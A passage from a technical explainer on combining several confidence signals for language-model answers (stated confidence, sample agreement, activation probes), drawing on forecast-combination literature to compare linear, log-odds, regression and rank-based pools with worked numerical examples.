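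When the correlation is above the ratio, the best weight for the weaker channel is negative, because the two channels tend to err in the same direction and the weaker one usually errs further. If the probe gives 0.70 and the weaker channel gives 0.80, both are probably too high, and the best estimate is somewhat below 0.70. The weaker channel's estimate helps determine how far to correct the probe's.

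These corrections are fragile in practice because a small mistake in measuring the correlation can change the weights greatly. Suppose that agreement between samples has avoidable errors with a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.12 for the probe. If their correlation is 0.85, the best weight for agreement is 0.02. At 0.90 it is −0.19, and at 0.95 it is −0.75. Radchenko and colleagues identify this region as unstable. Forecasters usually set negative weights to zero, which loses little accuracy here. At a correlation of 0.90, the negative weight would lower the error variance only from 0.0144 to 0.0143.

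A weaker channel can also make the pooled estimate worse if its weight is too large. Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, separate cases where pooling can beat every forecast from cases where one forecast is already as good as any pool. In their example of the second kind, one forecast comes from the true model and the other is the historical average. Weighting the two equally gives a higher mean squared error than using the good forecast alone, by a quarter of the variance that the good forecast explains.

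The same arithmetic applies when a confidence channel is averaged equally with the base rate. For Xi and colleagues' probe on TriviaQA, this would raise the Brier score by about a quarter of the resolution (0.116 / 4 = 0.029), from 0.081 to 0.110. Averaging the probe equally with a stated confidence that is near the base rate for every answer would raise the score by nearly as much.

### Many channels of equal quality

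Suppose now that there are n channels, all with the same error variance σ² and the same correlation r between every pair. By symmetry the best weights are equal. The average contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each multiplied by 1/n², so

variance of the average = σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) r σ² = σ² (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, m channels would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent channels that would do as well as the n correlated ones:

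effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n increases, this approaches but never exceeds 1/r. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives such limits for jointly normal errors and calls the upper bounds "remarkably low".

| Error correlation | 2 channels | 3 channels | 10 channels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | none |
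| 0.3 | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.70 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

When the channels' errors have a correlation of 0.6, ten channels are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than two. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) say in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* that one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

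The gain has a ceiling because adding channels shrinks only the second term of the variance, r σ² + (1 − r)σ²/n. That term comes from errors particular to each channel, while the first comes from errors that all the channels share.

Correlations between human experts often fall in the lower half of the table. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects figures of 0.76 to 0.79 for medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 for economic models and 0.84 to 0.97 for sports forecasts. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its yearly advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation was 0.60. Using such figures in the formula requires some care, because they measure correlation between forecasts rather than between errors. Two excellent forecasters agree closely because both are nearly right, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

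A low correlation isn't always a good sign either, because noise can lower it. In Broomell and Budescu's model, each expert combines a set of cues and adds some random noise. Two experts who use the same cues in the same way have a correlation of 1 / (1 + δ), where δ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the noise-free judgement. With δ = 0.25 the correlation is 0.8, and more noise would lower it further without giving either expert new information. For the same reason, agreement measured on three samples will have a lower error correlation with the probe than agreement measured on thirty. The three-sample score is still worse to pool, because the noise increases the score's variance but doesn't change its covariance with the probe.

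### The spread among the forecasts

The formulas so far describe averages over many answers, but one useful relation holds for every single answer. Let p̄ be the weighted average of the channels' probabilities pᵢ, with weights wᵢ that sum to one, and let y be the outcome, 1 or 0. Write each channel's error as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), square it, and take the weighted average:

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − y)² + 2(p̄ − y) Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)

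The last sum is zero, because deviations from an average cancel out. Rearranging gives

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread among the forecasts

where the spread is Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)². Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), built a method for pooling neural networks on this identity. They observe that a million identical networks contain no more information than one, and the identity makes the point exact: with no spread, there is no gain.

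In the York example, recalibration turned the stated 0.85 into 0.60. Suppose that the probe's 0.665 and the agreement of 0.6 need no correction. York is wrong, so y = 0 and the squared errors are 0.360, 0.442 and 0.360, with a mean of 0.3874. The average probability is 0.622, which has a squared error of 0.3865. Pooling therefore gains 0.0009, which equals the variance of the three probabilities. The gain is small because all three channels give the wrong answer similar probabilities.

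Using the raw 0.85 instead of 0.60 would make the spread twelve times as large, at 0.0112, but it would also raise the pool's squared error to 0.497. The extra disagreement would come from miscalibration, which also raises the average error. A larger spread helps only when the average error stays the same.

Krogh and Vedelsby found this trade-off when they tried to make networks disagree on purpose. They trained five networks of the same design on 200 examples of a simple function, holding out a different 40 from each network. This should increase the spread, but it also gives each network less to learn from. The average of the five did no better than when every network trained on all 200. In other set-ups, the pool sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

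The spread is useful in practice because it can be measured without labels. It is also a lower bound on the channels' average squared error, which equals the spread plus the squared error of their average, and the latter can't be negative. A wide spread therefore proves that at least some of the channels are far from the outcome, but a narrow spread doesn't prove that they are close to it, as York shows.

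*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) extends the identity to a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score. It also shows that equal weights are the best fixed weights if all the channels have the same expected score and every pair has the same average squared difference between its probabilities. Two channels form only one pair, so two channels with equal Brier scores should get equal weights whatever their correlation.

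The identity compares the pool with the average channel, but a pool can beat the average channel and still do worse than the best one. Someone who already has a good probe needs to know whether the pool beats the probe.

### Three channels together

Newbold and Granger extended the method to more than two forecasts in 1974, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, recount. Put the error variances and covariances in a square table Σ, with the variances on the diagonal. The best sum-to-one weights are

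w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΣ⁻¹1)

where 1 stands for a column of ones. At these weights, every channel's error has the same covariance with the pooled error. If one channel's covariance were lower, moving a little weight to it from the others would reduce the variance, so the weights couldn't have been the best ones.

Add agreement between samples to the earlier example. The standard deviations of the avoidable errors are 0.20 for the stated number, 0.14 for agreement and 0.12 for the probe. The error correlations are 0.3 between the stated number and agreement, 0.2 between the stated number and the probe, and 0.6 between agreement and the probe. All of these figures are invented. The table Σ is then

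| | Stated | Sampled | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.0400 | 0.0084 | 0.0048 |
| Sampled | 0.0084 | 0.0196 | 0.0101 |
| Probe | 0.0048 | 0.0101 | 0.0144 |

and the formula gives weights of about 0.18, 0.21 and 0.61. To check them, take the middle row: 0.18 × 0.0084 + 0.21 × 0.0196 + 0.61 × 0.0101 = 0.0118. The other two rows give the same figure up to rounding, and it is also the variance of the pooled error.

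| Channels pooled | Weights (stated, sampled, probe) | Error variance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 0, 0, 1 | 0.0144 |
| Sampled and probe | 0, 0.31, 0.69 | 0.0131 |
| Stated and probe | 0.21, 0, 0.79 | 0.0123 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.0134 |
| All three, best weights | 0.18, 0.21, 0.61 | 0.0118 |
| All three, if errors were independent | 0.17, 0.35, 0.48 | 0.0069 |

Pooling all three channels with the best weights reduces the error variance by 18%, from 0.0144 for the probe alone to 0.0118. If the channels' errors were independent, pooling would have reduced it by more than half. The pooled estimate has the same error variance as an average of 0.0144 / 0.0118 = 1.2 probes with independent errors.

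The stated number is the least accurate of the three channels, but adding it to the probe improves the estimate more than adding agreement does, because its errors are less correlated with the probe's. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar result from Hogarth (1978), that new experts who lower the group's average correlation can help more than new experts with the best individual records. Once the stated number and the probe are combined, adding agreement lowers the variance only from 0.0123 to 0.0118 and requires ten or more extra answers to every question.

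Equal weights give an error variance of 0.0134, which is still lower than the probe's but loses more than half of the available gain. Ignoring the correlations loses much less. The weights calculated by assuming independence, shown in the last row of the table, are 0.17, 0.35 and 0.48. With the real correlations, they give an error variance of 0.0121, almost as low as the best weights give. However, the variance calculated under independence is 0.0069, which greatly overstates the pool's accuracy. These comparisons also assume that Σ is known, and estimating it from a small set of labelled answers adds further error.

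Drawing more samples improves the pool even though it raises the correlation between agreement's errors and the probe's. Suppose agreement's error variance is 0.0196, of which 0.006 is sampling noise that a very large number of samples would remove. Removing it lowers agreement's variance to 0.0136 and raises the correlation from 0.6 to 0.72, because the covariance hasn't changed. The best pool's variance falls from 0.0118 to 0.0113. When one channel is noisy, covariances are therefore safer to compare than correlations.

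### Right-or-wrong outcomes

Nobody can observe q, so researchers work with raw errors, p − y, which are much larger than the avoidable errors. An answer with q = 0.8 is wrong one time in five, so even a channel that gives exactly 0.8 has a raw error of 0.8 when the answer is wrong and −0.2 when it is right.

Write y = q + u, where u is the part of the outcome that the channels' scores can't predict. For a given q, the variance of u is q(1 − q). Let N be the average of q(1 − q) over all answers, and call it the outcome noise. The raw error of channel i is

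pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − q) − (y − q) = eᵢ − u

so every channel's raw error contains the same u. Because q is the best probability given all the scores, u averages zero for any particular set of scores. It is therefore uncorrelated with every eᵢ, and the raw variances and covariances are simply the avoidable ones with N added:

covariance of raw errors = covariance of avoidable errors + N

Let N be 0.14, which is about what a set of answers with q near 0.83 or 0.17 would give. For the stated number and the probe, the raw covariance is 0.0048 + 0.14 = 0.1448, and the raw variances are 0.18 and 0.1544. The correlation is

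0.1448 / √(0.18 × 0.1544) = 0.87

where the avoidable errors had a correlation of only 0.2. The other two pairs change in the same way, from 0.3 to 0.88 and from 0.6 to 0.96. Anyone who computed raw correlations from labelled answers might conclude that the channels are nearly copies of one another.

The best weights are nevertheless the same. For any weights that sum to one, the variance of the pooled raw error is

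Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ (cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + N) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(eᵢ, eⱼ) + N (Σ wᵢ)²

and since Σ wᵢ = 1, the last term is just N. Adding a constant to a function doesn't move its minimum, so the weights that minimise the raw variance also minimise the avoidable variance. For the stated number and the probe, the two-channel formula with raw figures gives (0.1544 − 0.1448) / (0.18 + 0.1544 − 0.2896) = 0.0096 / 0.0448 = 0.21, exactly as before. The proof needs the weights to sum to one. If they could sum to something else, the noise term would change with them.

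The condition for adding a weaker channel also holds, as long as the correlation and the standard deviations come from the same kind of error, raw or avoidable. With raw errors, the stated number meets the condition, because its correlation of 0.87 is below √0.1544 / √0.18 = 0.93. Comparing that raw correlation with the avoidable-error ratio of 0.6 would wrongly exclude the stated number. Entering the raw correlation in the formula for the effective number of channels gives a ceiling of 1.15, but most of the error behind that figure is outcome noise, which no pool of these scores can remove.

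When the errors average zero, the Brier score is the variance of the raw error, so each Brier score in the example is 0.14 plus an error variance from the table. The probe alone scores 0.154, equal weights 0.153 and the best weights 0.152. Pooling with the best weights cuts the probe's avoidable error variance by 18% but its Brier score by less than 2%. Under rough assumptions, a test would need about a thousand labelled answers for a Brier gain of that size to reach twice its standard error.

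The best possible use of the same scores would give a Brier score of 0.14. The weighted average only gets down to 0.152 because it applies the same weights to every answer and can't give a probability outside the range of those it combines. A different formula might close some of the remaining 0.012 gap, for instance one that can give a higher probability than any single channel when the channels independently support the same answer.

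### Repeated guesses from one person

Psychologists have studied a human version of this problem by having one person guess the same quantity more than once. In 2008 Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each. Steegen and colleagues (2014) report that one group gave its second guesses immediately and another three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the gain was larger after the delay. Vul and Pashler estimated that an immediate second guess was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from another person, and a delayed one about a third.

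By that estimate, two guesses from one person are equivalent to single guesses from about 1.1 people when given together and 1.3 when given three weeks apart. If different people's errors are independent, the effective-number formula gives correlations of about 0.8 and 0.5 between the errors of one person's two guesses. The delay probably helps because people forget their first guess and think of different facts the second time.

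*The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (Van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) uses about 1.2 million guesses from contests at a Dutch casino. Visitors guessed how many objects were in a large glass container, and the true number was usually in the tens of thousands, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*. Many people entered more than once, so the researchers could estimate how accurate the average of a very long series of guesses from one person would be. It was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses from different people, according to the university's announcement, *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017). If different people's errors are independent, this limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between one person's errors.

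Drawing more samples from a language model resembles asking one person the same question repeatedly. Using the stated number and the probe is more like questioning that person by different methods. Winkler and Clemen compared adding methods with adding experts in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (2004), in which experts used several methods to judge how strongly pairs of quantities were correlated. Averaging over either methods or experts improved accuracy, with diminishing returns to both, but adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods.

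## Choosing a pooling formula

A weighted average keeps the pooled probability within the range of the channels' scores. Whether that is sensible depends on why the channels agree.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) uses a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin to explain the problem. Someone picks a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once. Each reports a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed, which is correct after one head. If they watched the same flip, the second report adds no information, so the pooled probability should stay at 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the probability is 4/5. The reports are the same in both cases, so no formula can give the right answer from the reports alone.

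In a variant from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the coin's bias is unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the forecasters must predict tomorrow's flip. After each sees one head, on different flips, they again both report 2/3, but the right pooled probability is now 3/4. The two heads are weaker evidence here because they share a cause. A coin biased towards heads tends to produce both, even if tomorrow's flip comes up tails.

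Agreement rates from two batches of samples are noisy measurements of the same signal, so averaging them mainly reduces noise. A probe of the model's internal activations and the model's stated confidence may draw on partly different information. If they do, an answer that scores high on both deserves more confidence than either score alone indicates.

### Three channels at 0.7

Suppose that half of all answers are correct and that three recalibrated channels each assign an answer a probability of 0.7. The linear pool is then 0.7, whatever the weights.

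Now suppose the channels are conditionally independent, meaning that among correct answers, a high score on one channel makes a high score on another no more likely, and the same is true among wrong answers. At a base rate of 0.5, Bayes' rule then gives pooled odds equal to the product of the channels' odds. Each channel's odds are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, so the pooled odds are 12.7 and the pooled probability is 12.7 / 13.7 = 0.93. Adding log-odds gives the same result, since 3 × 0.847 = 2.54 and sigmoid(2.54) = 0.93. With the earlier threshold of 0.8, the linear pool would send this answer to a checker, while the product would send it to the user unchecked.

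Most sets of channels probably fall somewhere between these two. For the cases in between, let channel i produce a signal xᵢ that follows a normal distribution, with mean μ for correct answers and −μ for wrong ones, and variance s² in both groups. Let r be the correlation between any two channels' signals within each group. The log-odds from one signal are the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at xᵢ:

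ℓᵢ = [(xᵢ + μ)² − (xᵢ − μ)²] / (2s²) = 2μxᵢ / s²

Because the channels are equally good and equally correlated, their mean signal x̄ holds everything that the n signals reveal about the answer. It has the same two means, μ and −μ, but its variance is s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, by the formula for the variance of an average. Putting x̄ and this variance into the expression above gives

pooled log-odds = 2μn x̄ / (s²(1 + (n − 1)r)) = Σ ℓᵢ / (1 + (n − 1)r)

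For three channels at 0.7 with r = 0.6, the log-odds sum to 2.54. Dividing by 2.2 gives 1.155, which is a pooled probability of 0.76. With r = 0 the formula gives the product of the odds, and with r = 1 it gives the average log-odds, so it covers both coin cases and everything between them. This is the same as multiplying the average log-odds by the effective number of channels, which is 1.36 here.

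A reasonable way to estimate this r is to correlate two channels' log-odds among the correct labelled answers, do the same among the wrong ones, and average the two figures. It differs from the correlation of avoidable errors and from the correlation between scores over all answers, which is higher because every useful signal rises when the answer is correct. If μ = s, for example, a within-group correlation of 0.6 becomes (0.6 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.8 over all answers, and using 0.8 in the formula would give 0.73 instead of 0.76.

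The pooled probability can even exceed the value that conditional independence gives. In the model that Satopää and colleagues propose, many small pieces of evidence for and against add up to decide the outcome, and each forecaster sees some of them. Suppose that three forecasters at 0.7 have each seen 30% of the evidence, and that any two of them have 60% of their shares in common. The paper's formula then gives a pooled probability of 0.78. If their shares didn't overlap at all, the three would have seen 90% of the evidence between them, and the pooled probability would be above 0.999. There is no obvious reason why a language model's channels would each draw on separate evidence like this, so r = 0 is already an optimistic assumption for them.

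### Counting the base rate once

When the base rate is not 0.5, each calibrated channel's log-odds already include it. Adding three channels' log-odds would count the base rate three times. Write b for the log-odds of the base rate, so that ℓᵢ − b is what channel i adds to it. The pool should start from b and add only the new evidence:

pooled log-odds = b + Σ (ℓᵢ − b) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies this to three channels at 0.7.

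| Base rate | Linear pool | Conditionally independent | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

If the model's base rate of correct answers on a set of questions is above 0.7, a score of 0.7 is evidence against its answer, and pooling three such scores gives a probability below 0.7. If the base rate is exactly 0.7, the scores add no evidence and the pooled probability is also 0.7.

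York's three scores after recalibration were 0.60, 0.665 and 0.6. With r = 0.6 and a base rate of 0.5, they pool to 0.66. Qwen3-14B's Brier scores on TriviaQA imply that it was right on roughly 73% of the questions, and using that base rate lowers York's pooled probability to 0.58. York is the wrong answer, so 0.58 is the better estimate.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives a correction of the same form from a model in which every forecaster starts from a common base rate and adds some evidence. For n equally good forecasters, each forecast gets a weight of 1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), and the base rate gets 1 − n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is negative unless the forecasters' information is perfectly correlated. This ρ is not interchangeable with r, because it is a correlation over all events and the paper converts probabilities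 with the normal curve or a related curve rather than log-odds.

### Why a linear pool is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that if calibrated forecasters of a yes-or-no event sometimes differ, the linear pool of their probabilities is not calibrated. The pooled probability is too close to the base rate on average. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extended the result to forecasts of any numerical quantity.

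An invented example shows how this happens. The base rate is 0.5, and two calibrated, conditionally independent channels give every answer either 0.8 or 0.2. Both give 0.8 to 34% of the answers, both give 0.2 to another 34%, and they differ on the remaining 32%. When both give 0.8, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, so 94% of those answers are correct, but the average is still 0.8. When both give 0.2, only 6% are correct. When they differ, the average of 0.5 matches the share of answers that are correct.

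Krüger gives the size of the problem. If a calibrated channel gives an answer probability p, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). For the pool in this example, p(1 − p) averages 0.1888, but the pool's actual Brier score is 0.1312. The difference of 0.0576 is exactly twice the average spread between the channels, 0.0288. The spread counts twice because it makes the pool's probabilities less confident and its real performance better, by the same amount each time. (Each channel alone has a Brier score of 0.16, and both figures lie 0.0288 away from it.)

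If the channels are calibrated, the expected underconfidence can be calculated from the spread, which can be measured without labels. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, recalibrated stated confidence and sampled agreement differed with a standard deviation of 0.114. An equal average of the two would have a spread of about 0.003, so its underconfidence would be only about 0.006 on the Brier scale, which is hardly worth correcting.

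Where the spread is larger, the correction is to move the linear pool p̄ away from the base rate ō by a factor k:

corrected probability = ō + k(p̄ − ō), where k = 1 + (average spread / variance of p̄)

The factor k follows from the fact that a calibrated score's covariance with the outcome equals the score's variance. The pool's covariance with the outcome is therefore the weighted average of the channels' variances, which exceeds the pool's own variance by exactly the average spread. Dividing this covariance by the pool's variance gives k, the slope of the best straight line for predicting the outcome from the pool. In the example, the average spread is 0.0288 and the variance of p̄ is 0.0612, so k = 1 + 0.0288 / 0.0612 = 1.47. A pooled 0.8 then becomes 0.5 + 1.47 × 0.3 = 0.94, the correct value.

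With real scores, a straight line is only an approximation, and it can give values above 1 or below 0. If you have labelled answers, it is easier to fit a Platt curve to the pooled score. Gneiting and Ranjan recommend the beta-transformed linear pool, which is similar but uses a different S-shaped curve.

Averaging can improve the calibration of raw scores. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that the linear pool often does well in practice because its input forecasts are overconfident, and averaging makes them less so. A linear pool of raw stated confidence and a raw probe score could therefore turn out roughly calibrated by luck. Recalibrating the channels first removes the overconfidence that averaging was offsetting, so the pooled score then needs a correction for underconfidence.

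### Moving forecasts away from the base rate

Forecasters call this kind of correction extremizing. Baron and colleagues (2014) raised the odds of the average forecast to a power a, which multiplies its log-odds by a. Satopää, Baron and others (2014) instead averaged the forecasts' log-odds and multiplied the result by a. When a is above 1, both methods push the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

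The practice has a fair record with human forecasters. Satopää and colleagues tried their overlap model on 123 questions about world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. The forecasts came from 44 "superforecasters", the top performers in a large forecasting tournament. The overlap model, which estimated from the forecasts alone how far to move the pool outwards, had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the average log-odds and 0.132 for the plain average of the probabilities. The model improved both reliability and resolution, but the test was small, and only 23 of the 123 events happened.

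The same paper reports that teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing. They share what they find, so each member's forecast already reflects most of what the others know.

Extremizing can backfire in several ways, most easily by pushing a forecast away from 0.5 when the base rate is somewhere else. If it rains on 10% of days in Phoenix, Arizona, a forecast of 40% is a bold forecast of rain, as Lichtendahl and colleagues observe, and moving it towards zero makes it less bold. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) likewise pushes forecasts away from the outcome's long-run average. On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B was right 6.6% of the time, three calibrated scores of 0.3 would be strong evidence in an answer's favour. With r = 0.6 they pool to 0.45, but a formula that assumes a base rate of 0.5 wrongly lowers the estimate to 0.24.

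Shared evidence is a subtler problem. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default, starting from a uniform prior over the default rate. With that prior, the probability of a default after d defaults in m loans is (d + 1) / (m + 2). Each expert has seen two past loans, including one they both saw, which defaulted. The first expert's other loan also defaulted and the second expert's didn't, so they report 3/4 and 1/2, which average to 0.625. Together they have seen two defaults in three loans, so the right probability is 3/5, or 0.6. The average counts the shared default twice, so the best pool is closer than the average to the base rate of 0.5.

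A language model's stated, sampled and internal confidence could share evidence in the same way. If familiar wording in a question raises the stated number, the agreement between samples and the probe score, the linear pool may already be too high, and extremizing would increase the error.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also compared the formulas on 1,056,724 American mortgages, of which 8.5% ended in default. They pooled the forecasts of three statistical models and measured the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome (lower is better).

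| Method | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.8206 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0.2347 | 0.8205 |
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.8229 |
| The fitted linear pool after a beta transformation | 0.2359 | 0.8229 |
| Log-odds pool with a fitted multiplier | 0.2329 | 0.8229 |
| Their own pool, with a base-rate term | 0.2327 | 0.8230 |

The beta transformation, which was meant to correct underconfidence, made the fitted linear pool perform worse than before, and worse than the plain average. A likely reason is that it took no account of the base rate, which was far from one half. It also worsened the fitted pool's log score on a second dataset, of used cars, from 0.2932 to 0.2953. The researchers' own pool moved the average away from the base rate for about 80% of the loans and towards it for the rest. It beat the log-odds pool only slightly, and the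 researchers chose one of its settings by its score on the test data, so the two pools are best treated as equal.

The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects more generally that the extremizing factor is one more number to choose. A factor that suited last year's geopolitical questions won't necessarily suit a new model answering trivia. With neither labelled answers from the task nor a good estimate of r, it is safer not to extremize.

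### Logistic regression as a pool

With labelled answers, there is no need to work out r, b and the multiplier separately. Take each channel's log-odds as an input and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is correct:

p = sigmoid(c + w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + w₃ℓ₃)

This is a log-odds pool whose weights come from the data. If the signals behave as in the derivation above, each weight should be 1 / (1 + (n − 1)r), and the constant c should be b(1 − n / (1 + (n − 1)r)). For three signals with r = 0.6, each weight is 0.45, and the constant is zero at a base rate of 0.5 and 0.31 at a base rate of 0.3. The regression therefore accounts for the overlap and the base rate without anyone measuring them.

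The form is also right when the channels differ in quality or in how closely they are related, if the signals are normal with the same variances and correlations for correct and wrong answers. The fitted weights then differ, and one of them can be negative. But conditionally independent channels should all get a weight of 1, whatever their quality. The log-odds of a weak calibrated channel already have little effect on the sum, because its estimates stay close to the base rate.

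If the weights sum to about 1, the pool is close to an average of the log-odds. If they sum to about 3, the three channels are contributing nearly separate evidence. A sum below 1 usually means the inputs were overconfident.

Platt scaling the channels beforehand makes no difference to an ordinary logistic regression, because the regression can stretch and shift the log-odds itself. Calibrating them with isotonic regression does make a difference, because it changes the shape of the scale. Neither kind of pool suits scores that cluster on a few values, as stated numbers do, so a plot of the pooled probabilities against the share correct is still needed. Fitted weights also need enough labelled answers to beat equal ones.

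### Scores of exactly 0 or 1

In a linear pool, a score of 1 from one channel can raise the result by at most that channel's weight. In a log-odds pool, an uncapped score of 1 makes the result 1 regardless of the other channels' scores, unless one of them is 0, in which case the sum is undefined.

The choice of cap matters more than it seems to. With two channels at 0.7, a third at 1, r = 0.6 and a base rate of 0.5, a cap of 0.99 gives a pooled probability of 0.95. A cap of 0.999, which Satopää and colleagues used for the superforecasters, gives 0.98. Changing the cap alone therefore cuts the implied chance of error by more than half.

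A better cap depends on how many labelled answers support the score. If all m answers at the top score were correct, a sensible cap is (m + 1) / (m + 2), the same rule as in the loan example. With 30 answers the cap is 0.97, and reaching 0.999 takes about 1,000.

### When only the order matters

Some uses require only a ranking of answers, not a probability for each. A team with time to check 200 of 10,000 answers only has to find the 200 least trustworthy. The corrections for underconfidence make no difference here because they don't change the order of the answers. In the mortgage results, the beta transformation clearly worsened the log score but did not lower the AUROC.

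The scale on which scores are added can change how answers are ranked. Suppose answer A has scores of 0.99 and 0.5, and answer B has scores of 0.8 and 0.8. The linear pool ranks B higher, with an average of 0.80 against 0.745 for A. The log-odds pool ranks A higher, because its log-odds add up to 4.6 against 2.8 for B.

Rank averaging avoids choosing between these scales. Within each channel, it sorts all the answers by score and replaces each score with its position divided by the number of answers. Tied answers get the average of the positions they occupy. The method then averages the results across channels. Because only the order within each channel counts, it needs no labels or recalibration, and a score of exactly 1 causes no problem. It can also include measures that were never probabilities, such as semantic entropy with its sign reversed, or CoCoA, a score that multiplies two channels'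 measures of uncertainty.

A drawback of ranks is that they discard the size of the gaps between scores. Answers at 0.51 and 0.99 can have nearly the same rank if few answers fall between them. A worthless channel also has as much influence as a good one unless someone lowers its weight, and a new answer can't be ranked without a set of earlier answers to compare it with.

### Matching the formula to the conditions

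In the table, ℓᵢ is a channel's log-odds, b the log-odds of the base rate ō, and p̄ the linear pool.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Noisy readings of one signal | Average of the probabilities or of the log-odds |
| Calibrated channels with partly different evidence, and a usable estimate of r | b + Σ (ℓᵢ − b) / (1 + (n − 1)r), turned back into a probability |
| Calibrated channels that differ widely, already in a linear pool | ō + k(p̄ − ō), with k from the spread |
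| Overconfident channels and no labels to recalibrate them | Linear pool, with no push away from the base rate |
| Plenty of labelled answers from the same task | Logistic regression on the log-odds, with a constant |
| Scores of 0 or 1 with no sound basis for a cap | Linear pool |
| Only the order of the answers matters | Rank average |

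## Setting the weights and testing the result

Calculating the best weights requires knowing how large the channels' errors are and how they are correlated. In practice, people estimate these figures from past results, and the resulting weights often do worse than a plain average. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the opening example of Bates and Granger's 1969 paper, in which two methods of forecasting airline passenger miles had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their plain average had one of 150. Over the following decades, forecasters repeatedly found that more elaborate weights did no better than plain averages. According to Qian and colleagues, Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after forecasting output growth in seven developed countries.

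Equal weights are not always best. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), which forecast the date of the season's first hard freeze, they did worse than most of the fitted combinations. Qian and colleagues also suspect that published results overstate how well the simple average performs. Forecasters usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest, which leaves forecasts of similar quality, and researchers have little reason to highlight cases where the average did badly. Nobody has screened a language model's confidence channels in this way, so a simple average may combine a good probe with a stated confidence that is 95 for nearly every answer.

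### Why fitted weights lose

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in the estimated weights. A weight fitted to a small sample differs from the best weight by a random amount, while equal weights differ from it by a fixed amount, which is small when the forecasts are about equally good. In that case, the squared bias from equal weights is less than the variance from estimating the weights, as Wallis (2011) restates the argument in *Combining Forecasts*.

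Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016), in *The forecast combination puzzle*, turn this into a formula. The usual variance of a pool treats the weight w as fixed. If w varies from sample to sample, independently of the new forecasts, the variance of the pooled error increases by

var(w) × var(e₁ − e₂)

If the weight and the forecasts come from the same data, the pool can also be biased even when both forecasts are unbiased. The "optimal" pool is then not guaranteed to beat equal weights, or even the forecasts it combines.

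A simulation measured the size of the effect using a series in which each value depends on the previous two. Two forecasts each used one of those two values, and the weight was fitted on 30 observations. When the forecasts were equally accurate, fitting the weight raised the error variance by 3–4% compared with equal weights. When the best weight was far from one half, fitting lowered it by up to about 15%. Weights fitted as if the errors were uncorrelated raised the error variance by at most about 1% in the first case and achieved most of the reduction in the second.

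Smith and Wallis likewise recommend ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. This advice works badly for right-or-wrong outcomes. In the earlier three-channel example, the stated number and the probe have Brier scores of 0.180 and 0.154. Inverse weighting gives the stated number a weight of 0.46, but the best weight is 0.21. The pooled estimate then has an error variance of 0.0151, which is worse than the 0.0144 of the probe alone. Both Brier scores include outcome noise of 0.14, which makes the weaker channel look nearly as good as the stronger one. Only the full formula, which includes the covariances, cancels out this noise.

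### The price of one weight

The same example can show how many labelled answers it takes for fitting to pay off. Write a two-channel linear pool as the probe score p₂ plus a correction:

pool = p₂ + w·d, where d = p₁ − p₂

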